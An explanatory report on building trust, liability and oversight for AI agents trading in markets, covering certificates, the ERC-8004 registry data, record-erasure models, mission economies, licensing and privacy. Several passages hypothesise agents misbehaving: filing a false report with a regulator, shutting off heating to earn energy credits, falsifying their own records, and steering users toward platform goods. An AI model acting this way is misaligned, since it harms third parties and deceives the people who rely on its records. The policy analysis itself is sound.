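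A certificate is a signed statement about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without a person's approval. Web browsers already check certificates to confirm a site's identity, but these certificates don't show whether the site's owner is honest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's research agenda proposes extending certificates to cover tested behaviour, such as respect for legal requirements. It also suggests a handshake, in which two agents check each other's certificates before they deal.

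Reputation networks would add a record of past conduct. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work without a central database. A marketplace signs a statement that a seller completed a sale, and the seller's agent keeps the statement. A later buyer's agent can check that nobody has altered it and decide whether to trust the marketplace that signed it.

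### An order for 2,000 umbrellas

Suppose a retailer's agent is trying to buy 2,000 umbrellas, and an unfamiliar supplier's agent offers them at £4 each. The table shows each stage of the £8,000 order under the proposed system.

| Stage | What protects the retailer | How a dishonest supplier could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's ID leads to a registered company | The company's owner on paper is a stand-in, or the ID is stolen |
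| Certificate | A certifier has tested the agent | The certifier did no real testing, or the supplier changed the agent afterwards |
| Reputation | Earlier buyers gave good ratings | The supplier wrote the ratings |
| Payment | A third party holds the £8,000 until delivery | The umbrellas arrive on time but break in the first wind |
| Remedy | The retailer reports the incident and seeks a refund | The company has closed, and its owner has registered another |

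Several checks in a row are much stronger than one, but only if they fail independently. If each of the first three independently stops 80% of dishonest suppliers, fewer than 1% get past all three. But if someone sells shell companies that already have a certificate and good ratings, a dishonest supplier can get past all three by buying one.

A certificate issued without proper checks can be worse than no certificate. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. Dishonest firms have the most to gain from looking honest, so a certificate that is easy to get tends to attract them.

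Refunds can also make developers and users careless, because they have less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if someone else reliably reverses them. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting refunds to users who pay for insurance.

### A registry that anyone could join

The best evidence on how such systems work in practice comes from ERC-8004, a set of public registries for agents that opened in January 2026. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent or review one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May.

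| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a working service | Reviewers flagged as fake | Rated agents left with no valid review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, or 7%, therefore seemed ready to do any work. The last column shows the results after the researchers removed reviews from accounts that appeared to belong to one party posing as many. The rules forbid owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

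Even honest reviews were hard to use because their scores measured different things. One score might record how often a service was available, and another how often it succeeded. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study that also found many registrations and little activity.

These results show that a reputation system without identity binding can be manipulated for very little money. A buyer's agent that trusted these ratings might boycott an honest firm because a rival had paid a few cents for bad reviews. The results don't show that every registry would fail, because ERC-8004 does not require a verified legal owner.

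### Who pays for the damage

Knowing who owns an agent helps a victim only if the law makes someone pay. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could do this. It could require a person or company to register each agent that makes contracts and take legal responsibility for everything the agent does. Or it could give agents legal personhood, as it does corporations, so that people could sue an agent in its own name.

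It may be difficult to hold an agent's registrant liable, because courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or prevent. An employer or other principal is usually liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. That limit is hard to apply to an instruction like "make $1 million". If an AI agent with that instruction sends a regulator a false report about a competitor, its owner can say she never asked for it, and she may have had no practical way to stop it.

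If an agent's registered owner always pays for the harm it causes, careful people may avoid useful agents, and developers, who are often better placed to prevent the harm, have less reason to do so. If owners are excused whenever they did not expect the harm, the victim bears the loss and owners benefit from knowing as little as possible. Dividing the cost between owner and developer would avoid both extremes, but a court would have to work out what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes, including a flawed model, bad input data and an attack by another agent.

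When several agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues propose treating the group as a single accountable body, much like a corporation. This makes sense for agents that someone has organised into a team, but it is much harder to apply to competing sellers' agents that arrive at high prices without any agreement.

If an AI agent were a legal person, it would owe the money itself, so a court would not need to determine what its owner knew. The agent would need assets that the court could seize. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a version called the A-corp, a legal entity listed in a public registry. Its agent signs each deal with a secret key, and the other party can check the signature against the registry in milliseconds.

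The main objection is that an owner could leave too little in the agent's account. Suppose a shortcut saves £2,000 but has a 10% chance of doing £100,000 of damage. The expected damage is £10,000, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would not take the shortcut. If a court can seize only the £5,000 in the agent's account, the expected loss is £500, and the shortcut is still profitable. The account would have to hold more than £20,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable.

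A legislature could require agents to hold a minimum sum of money or carry insurance, as many legislatures require of drivers. But a sum large enough to deter a big firm's agent could keep a small shop from having one. Shutting down an offending agent would also be a weak punishment if its owner could replace it with an identical copy the same day.

### Why a longer record can make things worse

Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to doubt that a longer record of an agent's conduct would be more useful. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent for ever for an accident, and buyers might concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable records even when newcomers were better. Agents might also erase or falsify their records.

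Pei (2024) modeled the erasure of records in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*. Players from two large groups meet at random, deal once and then meet new partners. Each deal produces a signal about how a player behaved, such as a review. The player can erase the signal or add it to his record, but he can't invent one. His next partner sees the record but not how many deals he has made. Restaurants do something similar when they pay customers to remove bad reviews.

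Pei proved that players who stay in this market long enough will almost never cooperate if cheating always pays better in the short run. The reasoning can be followed with a seller who gains £1 each time he cheats:

1. The seller can always erase a bad review, so cheating never makes his record worse.
2. He therefore delivers honestly only if the good review will raise the value of his record by at least £1.
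3. That value has a ceiling, because profits far in the future are worth little today. Suppose the best possible record is worth £20 more than an empty one.
4. At most 20 honest deals can each add £1. Once he reaches the ceiling, he has no reason to be honest again.

Up to half of the seller's deals might be honest if he makes 40 in his career, but at most 1% can be if he makes 2,000. A longer career therefore makes him less honest on average, whereas in most models of repeated dealing it makes cooperation easier.

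Players who stay for a medium length of time can sometimes do better. In one of Pei's solutions, newcomers earn established status by helping established members, who help nobody. The arrangement fails if members stay too long, because there are too few newcomers to make the status worth having. It also requires that players give up less by helping when the other person doesn't help in return. Ordinary trade often works the other way, since buyers want to buy more from a seller whose goods are reliable. In Pei's version of that case, sellers never supply good products in any equilibrium that survives small, private differences in what people want.

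The result is a reason to be wary of records that can be edited. One remedy would be for registries to publish the number of deals alongside the reviews, so that a seller with 2,000 deals and 20 reviews would look suspicious. ERC-8004 partly prevents erasure, because a withdrawn review stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. But its users can invent reviews, which Pei's model rules out. They can also transfer an agent's identity to a new owner, who could then benefit from a reputation that someone else had earned.

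### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose going beyond checks on single deals to design whole markets for agents. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to build something else.

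They worry that a crash among agents could spread to the wider economy. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could slow the spread of such a crash. A completely sealed economy would be useless, since people want agents to buy real things, such as hotel rooms and umbrellas. Separation could also weaken social norms if it kept human customers from seeing what the agents did and objecting to it.

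A special currency would also allow everyone to be given the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined dividing resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. The outcome passes his envy test if nobody would swap what they ended up with, including unspent money, for what someone else has.

Suppose three neighbours each have 100 credits, which they can also use in later auctions. An hour on a fast computer and a search of a medical database are for sale. Ana values the computer at 70 credits and the database at 30, Ben values them at 50 and 60, and Cara at 40 and 35. Their agents bid until Cara's drops out. Ana's agent gets the computer for 40, Ben's gets the database for 35, and Cara keeps her credits. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each neighbour.

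| Neighbour | Computer and 60 credits (Ana's outcome) | Database and 65 credits (Ben's outcome) | 100 credits (Cara's outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130 | 95 | 100 |
| Ben | 110 | 125 | 100 |
| Cara | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody would gain by swapping, so the auction passes. But even with equal budgets, people with less capable agents can do worse. If Ben's agent wrongly estimates that the database is worth only 30 credits to him, Cara's agent can win it for 30. Ben is left with 100 credits, although he would value Cara's database and her remaining 70 credits at 130. The auction still appears fair if the organisers judge it by the agents' bids. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

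### Who would set the missions

Agents could also earn currency for work towards a public goal, such as cutting a city's energy use. Tomašev and colleagues call this a mission economy, a term from debates about industrial policy. They think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because programmers can build the rewards into the market.

They also report five criticisms of earlier missions for human economies: planners treat disputed goals as if everyone shared them, rely too much on direction from the top, listen to too narrow a range of people, pick winners in advance, and overlook side effects. Agents could make the last problem worse. For example, an agent that earns credits for each unit of electricity a building saves might turn off the heating in January.

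Tomašev and colleagues assume that a consensus and suitable democratic processes would set the mission, but they don't say which body would decide or how it would settle disputes. This gap is serious because whoever issues the currency could direct a great deal of work without passing a law. Voters could remove an elected council that chose badly, but not a company that ran the market. A Model Specification Institution might set the mission, though it would then decide what agents should work for as well as how they should behave.

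Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy grid. Such trials would limit the damage from a badly chosen goal and show whether agents found ways to collect rewards without doing useful work.

### Licences and approved platforms

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need licences for particular trades, such as law, finance or running critical infrastructure. Unlike a human lawyer's licence, an agent's licence could cover millions of copies. This makes thorough testing affordable, but a flaw that the examiners missed would appear in every copy. The licensing body would also have to decide how large an update could be before the agent needed another test.

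Licensing seems most practical where an institution already controls access. A court can reject filings from unlicensed agents, and a bank can refuse to connect them to its payment system. Licensing would be much harder to enforce for ordinary shopping because, as Forter found, most orders from agents go through the same web pages that people use.

Governments could instead require agents to trade only on approved platforms, which would monitor them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a platform can ban a user who misbehaves, but that the same person can open another account. They also distinguish between agents that users bring to a platform and "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on that platform, but it may steer people towards what the platform prefers to sell and make it harder for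 them to leave.

An approved platform could therefore become the only place to trade and also control the agents that trade there. Requiring the platform to admit every licensed agent on equal terms would reduce this danger, if the regulator could detect subtler obstacles such as slow connections.

### Privacy and the power to exclude

Making agents identifiable also exposes the people behind them. Chan and colleagues warn that this could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people if their details leak. A record of which services an agent uses could help criminals choose whom to attack.

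*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system intended to reduce this exposure. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center holds the link to the agent but not the owner's name, and businesses see neither. An investigator has to obtain both pieces of information through a legal process to identify the owner.

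He and colleagues, who helped to build the system, acknowledge that its mathematics can't stop a state from identifying anyone if it can compel both agencies to cooperate. The design may therefore protect an owner well from companies and criminals but poorly from a government that wants to find its critics. The system also can't detect whether the registered owner is a stand-in for someone else.

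Other methods reveal less. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. For instance, an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing how much it has. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent only after something has gone wrong. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. This could help in cases like the suspicious visits to American government sites that researchers could not firmly attribute to any developer. But it depends on a supplier's records, so it would not work for an agent that someone runs on their own computer.

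Certification also favours large firms. If a certificate costs £5,000 a year, a business with 500 orders pays £10 per order, while one with 500,000 pays a penny. Public funding or a cheaper test for low-risk agents could narrow the gap.

If every market relied on one certifier, it could shut a firm out of all of them by withdrawing a single certificate. An official with a grudge against a firm would need to pressure only that certifier. Competing certifiers would spread this power, but firms could choose the most lenient one, as the experience with TRUSTe suggests. Chan and colleagues recommend outside oversight of certifiers and published accounts of how they test.

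### What existed by December 2026

China had gone furthest in setting standards. In May 2026, three authorities issued guidelines on agents (Yang, 2026, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*). According to Geopolitechs, the guidelines discuss research into registration platforms and digital identities. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) described a national framework with a unified identity system. The framework is guidance and does not require anyone to register an agent. The builders of the two-agency system planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of the year.

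The United States was at an earlier stage. In February, its standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agents, which National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes. NIST also published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The paper proposed a project but set no standard. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a conference talk on NIST's next steps in November.

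Companies already sell systems that register a business's agents and tie each one to a responsible employee or organisation, but agents from outside the business may not be able to use them. Shahidi and colleagues also mention a Cloudflare service that lets websites charge automated visitors. This makes heavy traffic more expensive but doesn't establish who is responsible for it.

The law had changed least, and in April *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argued that governments could extend their existing digital-identity laws to agents and make registration compulsory. The paper is not disinterested, because its proposal draws on protocols that a private company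 developed and still manages.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the tools for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour are less mature than other parts of this infrastructure. There are also few measurements of what any of it achieves. The figures from ERC-8004 are discouraging, but they come from a registry without verified owners. The Chinese system ties agents to verified people and companies, so it could provide a useful comparison. He and colleagues published their questions before the launch and promised to report the results. The most informative result for the boycott model would be whether firms that cheat through one agent can still find customers through the next.
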